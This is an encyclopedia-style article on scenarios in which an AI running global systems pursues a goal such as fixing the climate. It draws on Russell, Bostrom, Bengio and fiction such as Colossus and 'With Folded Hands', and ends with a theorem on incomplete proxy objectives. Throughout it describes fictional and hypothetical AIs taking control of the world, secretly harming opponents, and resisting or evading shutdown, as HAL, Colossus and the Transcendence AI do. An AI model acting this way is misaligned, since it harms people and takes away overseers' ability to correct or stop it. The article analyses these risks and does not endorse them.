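# Science-fiction scenarios in which an AI runs global systems and is given a vague goal such as improving the climate

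## The scenario and where it came from

In a recurring story about artificial intelligence (AI), people put a powerful machine in charge of the world's systems and tell it to repair the climate or keep the peace. The machine carries out the order in a way that ruins the people who gave it. Novelists and film-makers have used this plot for decades. AI researchers tell short versions of it to explain the technical worry that a machine could do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal very well.

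Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, described a climate version of the scenario on BBC Radio 4 in 2019. He imagined a very intelligent climate control system whose operators want to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial concentration. According to Wells's account of the interview in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, the system works out that the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings. If the operators then forbid it to kill anyone, it might instead persuade people to have fewer children, so that the population gradually dies out.

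The BBC's *AI could become 'an enemy of the human race' warns expert* reports that Russell feared a machine "too competent" at objectives that people have not thought through, whether or not it is conscious, rather than a revolt. Russell (2019) drew the same contrast in the New York Times between his climate machine and the Hollywood robot that wakes up and decides to hate humans.

The story has five steps, and each of them can fail separately.

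1. Someone gives the machine a goal. In Russell's example it is a number, the old concentration of carbon dioxide.
2. The machine reads the goal. It takes the number for the whole of the wish, although the people who set it also wanted to go on living.
3. It chooses the means, and the cheapest route to the number runs through the people.
4. It has the power to act on that choice, across the whole world.
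5. Nobody stops it.

Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker mostly accept that someone might give an AI a bad goal, since people do give bad instructions. They doubt that a machine clever enough to manage the climate would misread a simple request, or that anyone would give it control of global systems without testing it first.

### Systems, objectives and superintelligence

An AI system is a computer program that does work people need intelligence to do. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 introduction from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, applies the term to both search engines and autonomous weapons. The scenario depends on an agent, an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. A search engine might answer a climate query by suggesting fewer people, but it would not act on the suggestion.

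An AI system's objective is whatever its designers or users have set it to bring about. Under the usual approach, which Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, people consider a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, and they supply those objectives because the machine has none of its own. The objective is often a reward function, a formula that scores results and that the system learns to maximize. Such formulas leave things out. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that the person on the street would want a self-driving car to avoid collisions, but that she had often been stuck in San Francisco behind one that had stopped to avoid hitting something like a plastic bag in the wind.

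"Avoid collisions" is an underspecified goal because it omits things its author cares about, such as arriving. A vague goal is one that allows several readings. "Improve the climate" could mean cooler summers, more rain in dry places or less carbon dioxide. The goal in Russell's example is precise, since instruments can measure the concentration of carbon dioxide and the operators have named the value they want. But that concentration is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity used in place of what people want, which is presumably a planet that suits them. Replacing a vague instruction with an exact one would therefore not be enough to prevent the disaster in his story.

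In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was good at only one thing, and the scientific community doesn't because it is too loosely joined to count as an intellect. Superintelligence remains hypothetical. In the scenario, great ability gives the AI more ways to pursue its goal and also makes it hard to stop.

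Older versions of the story tend to imagine a programmer writing the objective into the machine. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, thought it likely that people would instead state goals in ordinary sentences. In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he noted that they already did this with language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. This changes the second step a good deal, because a system that can take an order in English must have some grasp of what English speakers usually mean by it, though Bengio allowed that the grasp might be imperfect.

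### From King Midas to the paperclip maximiser

The plot is much older than computers. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and realised too late that "everything" included his food and his family. Russell names the whole difficulty after the myth. He told Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, that a robot in the story should have asked Midas whether he was sure, and then offered him a way to point to the few objects he wanted turned to gold.

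In other tales, the request goes wrong for different reasons. Midas asked for the wrong thing. The sorcerer's apprentice gives a broom a sensible order, to carry water, but nearly drowns because he does not know how to stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man with a magic talisman wishes for £200. Factory machinery then kills his son, and the son's employer pays him exactly that sum. The wish was modest, and the harm came from how it was granted. Bostrom later called this kind of result perverse instantiation, the fulfilment of a goal's wording in a way its author would reject.

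The tales of granted wishes show distinct ways a request can go wrong, but they are not evidence of how machines behave, because a storyteller can make magic as literal or as spiteful as the plot requires. Writers on AI still use them. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier describes a proposed measure, the "genie coefficient", of the distance between what someone intended and what an AI agent did. He says that nobody has ever been able to specify an intention fully, and that people have managed because other people use judgement about what is reasonable.

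Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied the warning to real machines. His 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings* was a popular work on the potential of automation and, according to Markoff (2013), the risks of dehumanisation by machines. He made the argument most clearly in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), where he retold the stories of the apprentice and the monkey's paw. He concluded that if people use a machine that they cannot interrupt once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

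Wiener thought machines could be dangerous because of their speed, even without superintelligence. Checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them after ten or twenty hours of practice, and he thought that people might understand how a machine worked only after it had finished its task. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, closer to the modern scenario, a machine learns to direct a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival.

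The factory owner loses only his money, and he could have switched the plant off on any day of those six months if he had known. Wiener's argument therefore makes it plausible that people would fail to intervene, at least where events move fast or information arrives late. It gives much less support to the idea of a machine that nobody could stop even if they tried.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and also at MIT, usually gets the credit for the next version. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to work on the proof, killing everyone in the process. The attribution is shaky, because the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on a website for AI safety researchers, traces the idea only "possibly" to Minsky,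 in slightly different words. The example added a goal that has no bearing on human life. The people die because the machine has acquired the instrumental goal of getting more computers, which it seeks only because they help with the proof.

Minsky's views are clearer in his afterword to *True Names*, a science-fiction novella by Vernor Vinge. He argued that it is always dangerous to give up responsibility for understanding how our wishes will come true, and that the more methods we let a servant choose from, the more we expose ourselves to accidents (Minsky, 1984). This is a general version of the story's third step, and it applies to human servants as much as to mechanical ones. Yet Minsky found the catastrophic versions hard to take seriously because he was confident that people would test AI considerably before deploying it. Critics of the story still make much the same objection.

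Around 2000 the subject began to move from parable towards theory. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, gives much of the credit to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Bostrom's 2003 paper contains what became the standard example, the paperclip maximiser. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, leaving it with the single aim of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories and resists any attempt to change its aim.

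The goal is deliberately silly. Nobody is likely to give such an order, and as *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) points out, paperclips carry little emotional load compared with curing cancer or winning wars, so the reader can attend to the logic. Bostrom's paper treats misunderstanding more carefully than the example suggests, proposing that people could enlist a superintelligence to help work out the real intention behind their request, which would lower the risk from clumsy wording. He plainly thought such a machine could understand what people meant. He worried about the motivation its builders had given it, since a machine that understands a wish may still have no reason to serve it.

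### Other climate versions

A climate goal is less neutral than making paperclips, but somebody might actually give it to a machine, because governments and voters want the climate repaired. Unlike in the paperclip story, where people are merely in the way, people in Russell's story produce the excess carbon dioxide that the machine is ordered to reduce. Removing them therefore looks like a solution, though it might not restore the old climate.

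Researchers have told the climate story in several ways, and the harm does not always come about as it does in Russell's radio version. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 introduction describes a superintelligent system working on an ambitious geoengineering project, a deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate. The system wreaks havoc on the ecosystem as a side effect, because its goal does not mention the ecosystem, and it treats human attempts to stop it as a threat. The system need not target anyone. The introduction compares humanity to ants whose hill is about to be flooded for a hydroelectric project by engineers who bear them no malice.

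Russell also gives an example of this second type. In an interview in the NZ Herald's *Artificial intelligence*, he imagined people using an AI to fight ocean acidification. The AI's method uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that such a machine would ask about the oxygen before it began.

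In Bengio's version, from his 2023 essay, somebody asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that decimates the human population. Bengio gives two reasons: humans are the main obstacle to fixing the climate crisis, and the instructions "were not clear enough on what harm meant". The second reason sets his example apart because it suggests that whoever gave the instructions thought about harm but failed to define it. In Russell's radio version, the ban on killing is clear and the machine obeys it, but it reduces the population by lowering the birth rate. Russell's version is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to make the order safe by adding prohibitions. It is also a less convincing disaster, since the plan would take generations and people would have time to notice and change their minds.

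Bengio used his example to support the conditional claim that an autonomous superintelligence whose goals do not strictly include human well-being could behave catastrophically. Like the other examples, it was not a forecast. He granted that such a system might not behave this way and that people may learn to build such systems well. But he answered that nobody yet knew how, and that a large difference in power between the machine and humanity could magnify even a slight mismatch in goals. When he repeated the example to Mannie (2023) of Global News, she introduced it with the monkey's paw.

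Russell has also applied the comparison to the cause of the climate problem. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he said in another NZ Herald article, arguing that society gave it the fixed objective of maximising profit and that it has outwitted the rest of the human race. Bengio likewise treats corporate profit as a proxy for useful goods and services, and pollution as one result of the gap between them. The industry is a real example of a badly chosen objective damaging the climate, but it fits less well with the powers the scenario gives the machine. Russell called the industry "a sort of a superintelligent entity", but corporations do not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because they are not integrated enough to be a single mind and perform much worse than one person in many fields.

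## How novels, films and television tell the story

Fiction writers can simply give a machine the unity and reach that a corporation lacks. They were doing so by 1947, three years before Wiener's popular book on automation. The table lists ten well-known or instructive works, including one computer game, and is not a representative sample. The fifth column names the human mistake that each plot depends on.

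| Work | Order or purpose | Systems controlled | What the machine does | Human failure | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands", novelette by Jack Williamson (1947) | Serve and obey people, and guard them from harm | Businesses, policing and eventually daily life on many planets | Forbids anything risky and operates on the brains of people who resist | The inventor makes his robots invulnerable; customers accept free help | The robots stay in control |
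| "The Evitable Conflict", story by Isaac Asimov (1950) | Manage the economy and let no human being come to harm | The economies of the world's four regions | Makes small, deliberate errors that damage its opponents | Officials blame the errors on sabotage | The machines stay in charge, perhaps for the best |
| *Colossus*, novel by D. F. Jones (1966) and film (1970) | Prevent war | American nuclear missiles, then Soviet ones | Joins its Soviet counterpart and rules by threat | The president hands over the missiles despite the designer's doubts | Colossus rules the world |
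| *Teens in the Universe*, Soviet film (1974) | Improve the worker robots | The robots of a distant planet | "Improves" the inhabitants as well | The inhabitants let some robots redesign others, without a clear limit | Nearly everyone dies out |
| *I, Robot*, film (2004) | Follow Asimov's Three Laws | All commercial robots | Puts society under rigid control to save humanity from itself | One computer can command every robot | The heroes destroy the computer |
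| *Robopocalypse*, novel by Daniel H. Wilson (2011) | No order; it wants to save life on Earth | Automated machines everywhere, through a virus | Turns them on people | Nobody stops the virus in the year before the attack | Civilisation collapses, and several voices look back on the war |
| *Transcendence*, film (2014) | No order | Computers across the internet, and money from the stock market | Copies itself, funds its own research and repairs ecosystems | Scientists upload a colleague's mind | A virus defeats it |
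| *The 100*, television series (from 2014) | Save the Earth from overpopulation | Nuclear weapons | Forces a nuclear war | Its makers lose control of it | It later seeks full control of the survivors |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, film (2015) | Create "peace in our time" | An army of copies of itself | Tries to take over the world | An inventor builds it in private | Another AI defeats it |
| *Universal Paperclips*, game (2017) | Make paperclips | A small business, later an intergalactic one | Expands without limit | Nobody says how many are enough | The business pushes humanity aside |

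### Three plots that look alike

These works mix three plots in which things go wrong for different reasons. In the first, the machine takes its order literally and carries it out in a way nobody wanted, which Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. In the second, it pursues its goal and destroys something the order left out. In the third, it understands well enough what people want but decides that it must rule or remove them anyway, for their own good or the planet's.

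The stories differ in what would have saved the people in them. If the machine takes its orders literally, better wording would have saved them. If it ignores whatever it wasn't told to protect, a longer list of things to protect might have restrained it. Neither would have helped much if the machine understood its orders and overruled the people who gave them.

The film *Singularity* (2017) is a clear example of an AI taking its goal literally. Its supercomputer, Kronos, has instructions to end all wars. It reasons that humans cause war and that it should therefore end war by killing all of them.

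D. F. Jones's *Colossus* gives a similar order a more believable setting. A future North American state has built a computer to take the hardest decisions for its president. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* explains that people trust the computer because it can absorb more data than any human, and faster, and decides without emotion. Its designer, Charles Forbin, doubts that a machine should be given absolute military power, but the president is eager to be rid of the burden. According to the publisher's synopsis from Hachette Australia, the president hands over full control of the missiles and announces to the world that he has ensured peace. The Soviet Union replies that it has a supercomputer too, called Guardian, and Colossus asks to communicate with it. The request worries Forbin because Colossus should not be able to ask for anything.

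In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, two computers use their countries' nuclear weapons to take over the world. Strange Horizons quotes Colossus: "The object to construct me is to prevent war. This objective is now attained." The magazine more or less accepts this, and treats power over humanity as necessary for the machine to secure world peace. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film instead describes a rebellion in which the computer develops ambitions of its own and ignores all commands.

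The plot of *Colossus* doesn't settle whether the machine wants power for its own sake or needs the missiles to prevent a war. When its creators secretly try to regain control, it watches them and then kills enough people to force a surrender, which it would have reason to do in either case. On both readings, the order was fairly clear. The governments wanted to end war and to go on governing, but they gave the machine only the first goal, so the story is also partly about what they left out.

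Of the works in the table, the game *Universal Paperclips* is the purest version of the omission plot. Frank Lantz based it on Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that he admits gave him trouble sleeping. The player takes the part of the AI in what begins as a basic market simulator. Within hours, the player is running a ruthlessly efficient enterprise that spans galaxies and has pushed the human race out of the way. The player does this damage without malice, by trying to make more paperclips, much as Bostrom's machine would.

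*Teens in the Universe* comes closer to Russell's climate machine than most of the American films do. The people of a distant planet built worker robots, and then higher-ranking robots that could improve the workers. The higher-ranking robots decided to improve the people too, by removing every trait the robots thought kept people from being happy. The procedure also removed their drive to reproduce. By the time the film begins, the only survivors are the descendants of people who were on an orbital station when the robots started. As in Russell's version with the ban on killing, the population dies out because people stop having children, although in the film this seems to be a by-product of making them content.

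A similar disaster can also happen without an instruction causing it. In the game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), a swarm of self-replicating war machines stops responding to commands after a glitch. The machines consume organic matter for energy and building material until they have wiped out all life on Earth. The disaster comes from a fault in a weapon that no one can reliably stop, so stating the goal more carefully would not have helped.

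### Asimov's laws and Williamson's reply

An obvious repair for an order that leaves things out is a standing rule against hurting people. Isaac Asimov, an American science-fiction writer, built a long series of stories on that idea. His Three Laws of Robotics put a robot's duties in order of priority:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, allow one to come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the first law.
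3. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first or second law.

Deseret News (2026) describes the laws as ethical principles written into the foundational programming of every robot in Asimov's work. They let him move away from the older plot of the robot that destroys its maker, which he called "the Frankenstein complex". Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* reports that Asimov attributed the fear of robots to ignorance and superstition and, to a lesser extent, to the self-interest of the rich and powerful.

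In "The Evitable Conflict", four supercomputers known as the Machines manage the economies of the Earth's four regions in 2052. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, discovers that they have been making errors that cause inefficiency. The errors have hurt several people and companies connected with the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines. Byerley suspects the Society of disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to undermine them, and wants to suppress it. Susan Calvin, the series' expert on robots, tells him that the Machines are making the errors on purpose.

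Her explanation depends on a small change to the first law. As written, the law protects each human being, but the Machines have generalised it to protect humanity, so they may hurt a few people slightly if everyone else benefits. The change also raises the priority of the third law, self-protection, which was supposed to come last among a robot's duties. The Machines have recognised that peace and prosperity depend on them, so they can now treat a threat to themselves as a threat to the whole human race, which makes staying in charge an instrumental goal. In later novels Asimov turned the generalised first law into a "Zeroth Law" that ranks above the other three.

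The Machines keep all this secret to avoid anger and resistance. Their secrecy places the story among those in which the machine understands people, since a machine that had simply misread its orders would have no reason to hide its actions.

Asimov did not write the ending as a catastrophe. Byerley is at first horrified that humanity has lost any say in its future. Calvin replies that people never really had one, because the need to survive always left them at the mercy of economic and environmental forces, and that the Machines can manage the Earth's resources better than people ever did. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem praised the story's central theme as valuable for thinking about the future.

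Jack Williamson had already taken a darker view of the same idea. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, Stoddard reads Williamson's "With Folded Hands" as a reply to Asimov, who had stated his laws explicitly in a 1942 story. Stoddard argues that Williamson kept Asimov's well-meaning robots but presented them from a different perspective. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, helped formulate the laws and published both "With Folded Hands" and Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict".

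Williamson's robots, the humanoids, follow a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. These duties conflict when people order the robots to let them do dangerous things. In the version printed in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), Underhill, who sells clumsier robots, tells a humanoid that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. It answers that this is impossible under the Prime Directive. When he drives through a stop light, another humanoid tells him that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings" and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

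The same humanoid tells Underhill not to fear its power, because humanoids cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another". This exception, which does not appear in the directive on their name plates, lets the robots weigh one person's injury against another's, much as Asimov's Machines do. They also operate on people who resist, to make them happy under supervision. The humanoids' inventor, an old man named Sledge, tries to destroy their central brain with Underhill's help but fails. After surgery, he has no memory of his former life and says he is happy.

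The 1947 and 1966 stories differ most in how people lose control. In Jones's story, one president gives away the missiles in a single decision. In Williamson's, the humanoids offer free trials and ask for people's property in exchange for their service. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid says he no longer has to work. A customer returns an android after seeing the better product. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, stops financing Underhill's agency. Most of these decisions make sense to the people who make them, and nobody has to decide that robots should run the world.

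In both plots, people removed the off switch on purpose. Sledge's scientific discovery had led to a war that destroyed his planet, and in his grief he designed robots that people could not exploit. In *Colossus*, according to Wikipedia's *Colossus (novel)*, the government intends its transfer of nuclear weapons to be irreversible. Sledge has a reason for this, since a guardian that anyone can switch off cannot protect people from one another. After a war, people may seem a greater danger to each other than a guardian they cannot switch off.

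Williamson wrote the novelette just after the Second World War, with the atomic bomb in mind. In 1991 he said that his working theme had been a perfect machine that proves perfectly destructive. He also later saw his early childhood in the story. He had spent his first three years on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib too long, and he felt overprotected by people he could not hate because he loved them. Underhill is in roughly the same position at the end, when he sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

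### Vague orders and environmental motives

Few of these plots depend on an order as vague as "improve the climate". "Prevent war" and "make paperclips" are clear enough. Vagueness matters most in two of the older works. Williamson's humanoids take "harm" to include the smallest risk of injury, so they forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, according to the Kirkus Reviews notice of the later novel, *The Humanoids*. The Soviet robots have their own idea of what it means to "improve" somebody. In both, asking people early enough what they wanted might have changed the outcome, at least if the robots had been built to accept the answer.

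Ultron's goal of "peace in our time" is as vague as either of these, but the film soon becomes a battle between superheroes and Ultron's copies of itself. A.L.I.E., the AI in *The 100*, has to judge how many people are too many, and the drama comes from how drastically she acts on that judgment.

None of the ten machines is following a human order to repair the climate. When the motive is environmental, the machine has usually decided for itself that people are the problem. Archos, the AI in *Robopocalypse*, decides that it must exterminate humankind to prevent the destruction of life on Earth. Its reasoning about people and nature resembles that of Russell's machine, but it has no instruction to misread, so the novel is a poor guide to the danger of careless instructions.

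The AI in *Transcendence* is the uploaded mind of a scientist, Will Caster, who copies himself across the internet so that nobody can switch him off. He talks of transcending humanity, which a *Time* magazine reviewer took to mean subduing and devouring it. In the end he appears to be benevolent and uses his powers to repair the Earth's ecosystem. This is roughly what people in the climate scenario would ask an AI to do, but other people stop him.

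Fictional AIs are more often told to keep the peace than to improve the climate, probably because a defence computer controls weapons from the start. *Colossus* has to explain only why a president would hand over the missiles. A story about a climate computer would begin with thermometers and perhaps power stations, and the writer would have to invent the steps from there to disaster.

In some stories, an AI ordered to keep the peace also mostly succeeds. In Orson Scott Card's novel *The Memory of Earth* (1992), people who fled the weapons of Earth live on another planet under a benevolent AI, the Oversoul, which stops them from thinking about weapons and so from developing them. Trouble starts when the Oversoul wears out, and it sends the inhabitants visions to try to tell them it is failing. Its control over their thoughts would alarm most readers, but it has not misinterpreted its task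 or turned on anyone.

### What drama requires

A film needs a conflict that an audience can watch. Some scholars expect that a real takeover attempt by an advanced AI would be a by-product of goals unrelated to hatred of people, and that it would succeed or fail quickly, which would give a screenwriter little to show. Fictional takeovers usually involve a long struggle against a malicious machine with recognisably human motives. The machine often fights with humanoid robots, although germs would be more effective if it wanted to kill everyone. Bostrom calls this preference for scenarios that make a good plot "good story bias".

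The two versions of Asimov's idea show the bias toward visible villains. In "The Evitable Conflict" the Machines protect their position through small economic errors, and the story consists largely of officials discussing production problems. The film *I, Robot* borrows major elements of the story and gives the Machines' part to a single computer, VIKI. Like them, VIKI infers from the Three Laws that it must protect humanity as a whole. It then takes remote control of the commercial robots and uses them to police the streets. The film turns a policy that nobody noticed into a villain the heroes can fight.

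Writers usually give the human characters a way to defeat the AI. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), becomes convinced that the crew's willingness to shut it down endangers the mission. It kills most of them, but the surviving commander reaches the computer and deactivates it. In *Transcendence*, a virus made from Caster's own source code defeats him. A writer for *Vice* called this a folly because such an intelligence would have rearranged its programming long before. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer trying to launch a nuclear war works out that both sides would lose, and stops. Wiener feared that the war-gaming machine he described would lack this insight.

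Even Williamson's ending changed when the story became a novel. Campbell asked for a conclusion in which people defeat the robots through mental powers that he and Williamson later named "psionics". The original has no villain to defeat and no off switch within reach, and Campbell evidently thought a longer book needed some way for people to escape.

Antoni Smuszkiewicz, a Polish literary scholar, surveyed stories of robot uprisings in 1990 and compared them to horror fiction, where something disrupts a stable world and destroys the characters' trust in it. He drew particular attention to stories in which robots endanger human lives without rebelling or breaking the laws of robotics, such as two by Konrad Fiałkowski. These stories are closer to the scenario that AI researchers describe. Smuszkiewicz also found that the robot uprising had become less prominent in Poland, though it lasted longer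 there as parody.

Filmmakers have not abandoned the revolt. *The Electric State* (2025) takes place after a civil war between people and robots.

### What researchers have counted

Quantitative studies of AI in fiction tend to count characters rather than the kinds of instruction AIs are given. Cave, Dihal, Drage and McInerney (2023) examined the 142 most influential films featuring AI from 1920 to 2020. They found 116 creators of AI, of whom nine (8 per cent) were women. The films tend to show these creators as lone geniuses or to connect them with the military or a large corporation, as *Colossus* and *I, Robot* do. This affects who gives the AI its goal. An inventor working alone, or a president with a secret project, has few colleagues who might ask what the machine will do with its instructions. Scientists think an isolated genius is unlikely to be the first to build a machine with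 general intelligence.

In *Reflecting on the Presence of Science Fiction Robots in Computing Literature* (2019), Omar Mubin and colleagues searched research articles for 21 well-known fictional robots to learn what engineers and scientists take from these stories. They chose the robots using a hall of fame at Carnegie Mellon University and a list from the film database IMDb. WALL-E, the rubbish-collecting robot of the 2008 film, had the most mentions, with 20. HAL 9000 had 15, and the Terminator had only two. The researchers classed 60 of the 121 mentions as utopian, 40 as neutral and 21 as dystopian.

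The numbers are small, and they measure what researchers chose to cite rather than what fiction contains. One paper that mentions HAL as a dystopian example blames its designers for failing to prioritise its goals properly. This treats HAL's murders as the result of badly specified goals, which is how many AI researchers would now prefer to tell the story.

Neither count measures how often a fictional machine misreads its orders. A study that did would have to sort works by why things go wrong, which would take judgement. *Colossus*, for example, could be classed under literal reading, omission or plain ambition.

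Other scholars doubt that such stories can tell us much about AI. Drawing on the science-fiction scholar Isabella Hermann, Grba (2025) argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* that fictional AI can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts, because it is primarily drama made for popular consumption. Hermann has suggested that humanoid robots and conscious machines distract people from the present risks of AI and may be better understood as comments on society. This seems right about *The Terminator* and, given what Williamson said about the bomb and his crib, about "With Folded Hands". The reasoning in a story may still have value, because a reader who doesn't believe in the humanoids can check whether a rule against harm would have the consequences Williamson describes.

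Grba also criticises the researchers' own versions of the story, arguing that Russell's warnings about machines that optimise a fixed objective assume that human interests are universal and never conflict. This criticism applies less to the better stories, which show people's interests conflicting. Asimov's Machines do small harms to a political movement that opposes them, and the president in *Colossus* speaks for one side in a cold war. Underhill loses his livelihood to the humanoids while his customers ask for refunds so that they can have a humanoid.

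## What a climate goal leaves out

Underhill and his customers wanted different things from the humanoids, and people would want different things from a repaired climate too. A farmer in a cold country might welcome warming that lengthens his growing season but ruins harvests nearer the equator. Anyone who writes a climate goal for a machine has to settle such conflicts or leave them to the machine. The goal can also go wrong without any such conflict, because even one person with one interest rarely writes down everything he wants.

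### Vague, underspecified and wrong goals

The goal "improve the climate" doesn't specify whose climate should improve or how to measure improvement, and a policy that improves one measure can worsen another.

A goal such as improving the climate also leaves open when the improvement should come. Economists who compare climate policies often look for the one that maximises a formula for social welfare. The formula requires a discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year that people must wait for it. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) note in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* that two established models of this kind give widely different results, mainly because they use different discount rates, and that no uniform theory settles the choice. The economists who built the models made different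 choices where the rate was left open, without misreading any instruction.

Such a blank becomes dangerous if a machine fills it without asking, which the uncertain machines that Russell proposes would not do.

The goal "Return carbon dioxide to 280 parts per million" (280 molecules in every million molecules of air) gives an exact measure, and a deadline would add an exact date, but the goal is underspecified because it omits people, crops and rivers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares the problem to contracts, which economists have long known to be incomplete because the parties make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every contingency takes a lot of work. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts, much as other people's judgement does for ordinary requests in Schneier's account.

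"Reduce carbon dioxide as far as possible" is the wrong goal. Plants need the gas to grow, and without its warming effect much of the planet would freeze. A list of things to protect might restrain an AI with this goal, but the AI would still be working towards an atmosphere that nobody wants.

The line between wrong and underspecified goals is not always sharp. King Midas's wish can seem wrong, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it incomplete, because he did want gold and failed to mention that he also wanted to eat. The distinction matters mostly when someone has to repair the goal, since they can try to add what is missing from an incomplete goal but have to start again with a wrong one.

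### What happens to the things a goal omits

An omission from a climate goal would be harmless if the machine left alone whatever the goal did not mention. People would get a better climate and no other changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about when such omissions are harmful in a simplified world.

In that world, a human cares about *L* features, which might include clean air, food and free time, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, and each feature has a minimum below which it cannot fall. The human can change the world only through a robot. She gives it a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the features, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

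A list of numbers *s* represents the state of the world, with one number for each feature. The human's welfare is a function *U*(*s*) that rises with every number on the list. A state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every number, so this condition limits how high the numbers can go together. The robot maximises a different function, which depends only on the *J* numbers the human has named.

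Their first result is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the proxy omits wetland, and some wetland remains in the final state. The robot could then raise its score by giving up a little wetland and using the freed budget on something the proxy counts, so the state was not final. The same argument applies to every omitted feature, and it doesn't assume that the robot dislikes or misunderstands wetlands.

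Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this does not show that people end up worse off. The gains could outweigh the losses if the omitted features matter little, or if even their lowest possible levels are comfortable.

Their second result gives conditions under which the losses outweigh the gains. For every level of welfare, however low, the set of possible worlds at least that good must be compact, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If this holds and at least one omitted feature has a low enough minimum, the robot eventually pushes welfare below whatever level one picked, regardless of which features the human named and what method the robot uses. Compactness is also necessary, because without it a robot could push some incomplete proxy to its limit while welfare kept returning to an acceptable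 level.

Under some further technical assumptions, the condition holds when returns diminish, so that each extra unit of a feature adds less welfare for the resources it uses, and eventually almost none. Most things people value probably have diminishing returns.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, since community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two features the designers choose.

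The formulas also give an idea of the size of the loss. An even split provides 5 units of each feature, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the plain sum of two features and the other two cannot fall below zero, the robot ends with about 7.1 units of each named feature, for a total of 14.1. That is about 30 per cent less than the best possible result, which is bad but not catastrophic. The catastrophic version of the theorem requires a much lower minimum for something people value a great deal. In the climate story, this is the number of people alive, which can fall to zero.

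The theorem only partly fits Russell's climate machine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a proxy of which more is always better, but a machine with a target of 280 parts per million has nothing more to gain once the concentration reaches 280. If it can get there by capturing carbon from the air, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to sacrifice people as well. That changes if the operators ask for the fastest possible return to 280, because every field and power station that people use could then be used to speed up the work. An order to reach 280 by a generous deadline would be much safer than an order to reach it as soon as possible, although both leave out the same things.

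The theorem relies heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that the robot can bring about any state the budget allows, which gives it the total control that the story also requires. The second is that the robot pursues the proxy itself rather than what its author meant by it, so the theorem does not show whether a highly capable system would interpret its orders that way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot holds every omitted feature at its present level, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But the robot would then have to avoid disturbing a large number of things that nobody has listed. A climate machine could hardly do this, because almost everything outdoors depends on the climate it is supposed to change.

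The other remedy is to let the human revise the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this gains nothing, because the robot might wreck an omitted feature for a tiny improvement as soon as it starts, so the cautious choice is to switch it off at once. Regular revision works better if the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from the omitted features only what it can use for the named ones. The human can then name the features she currently cares about most, let the robot make small changes, look at the result and rewrite the list.

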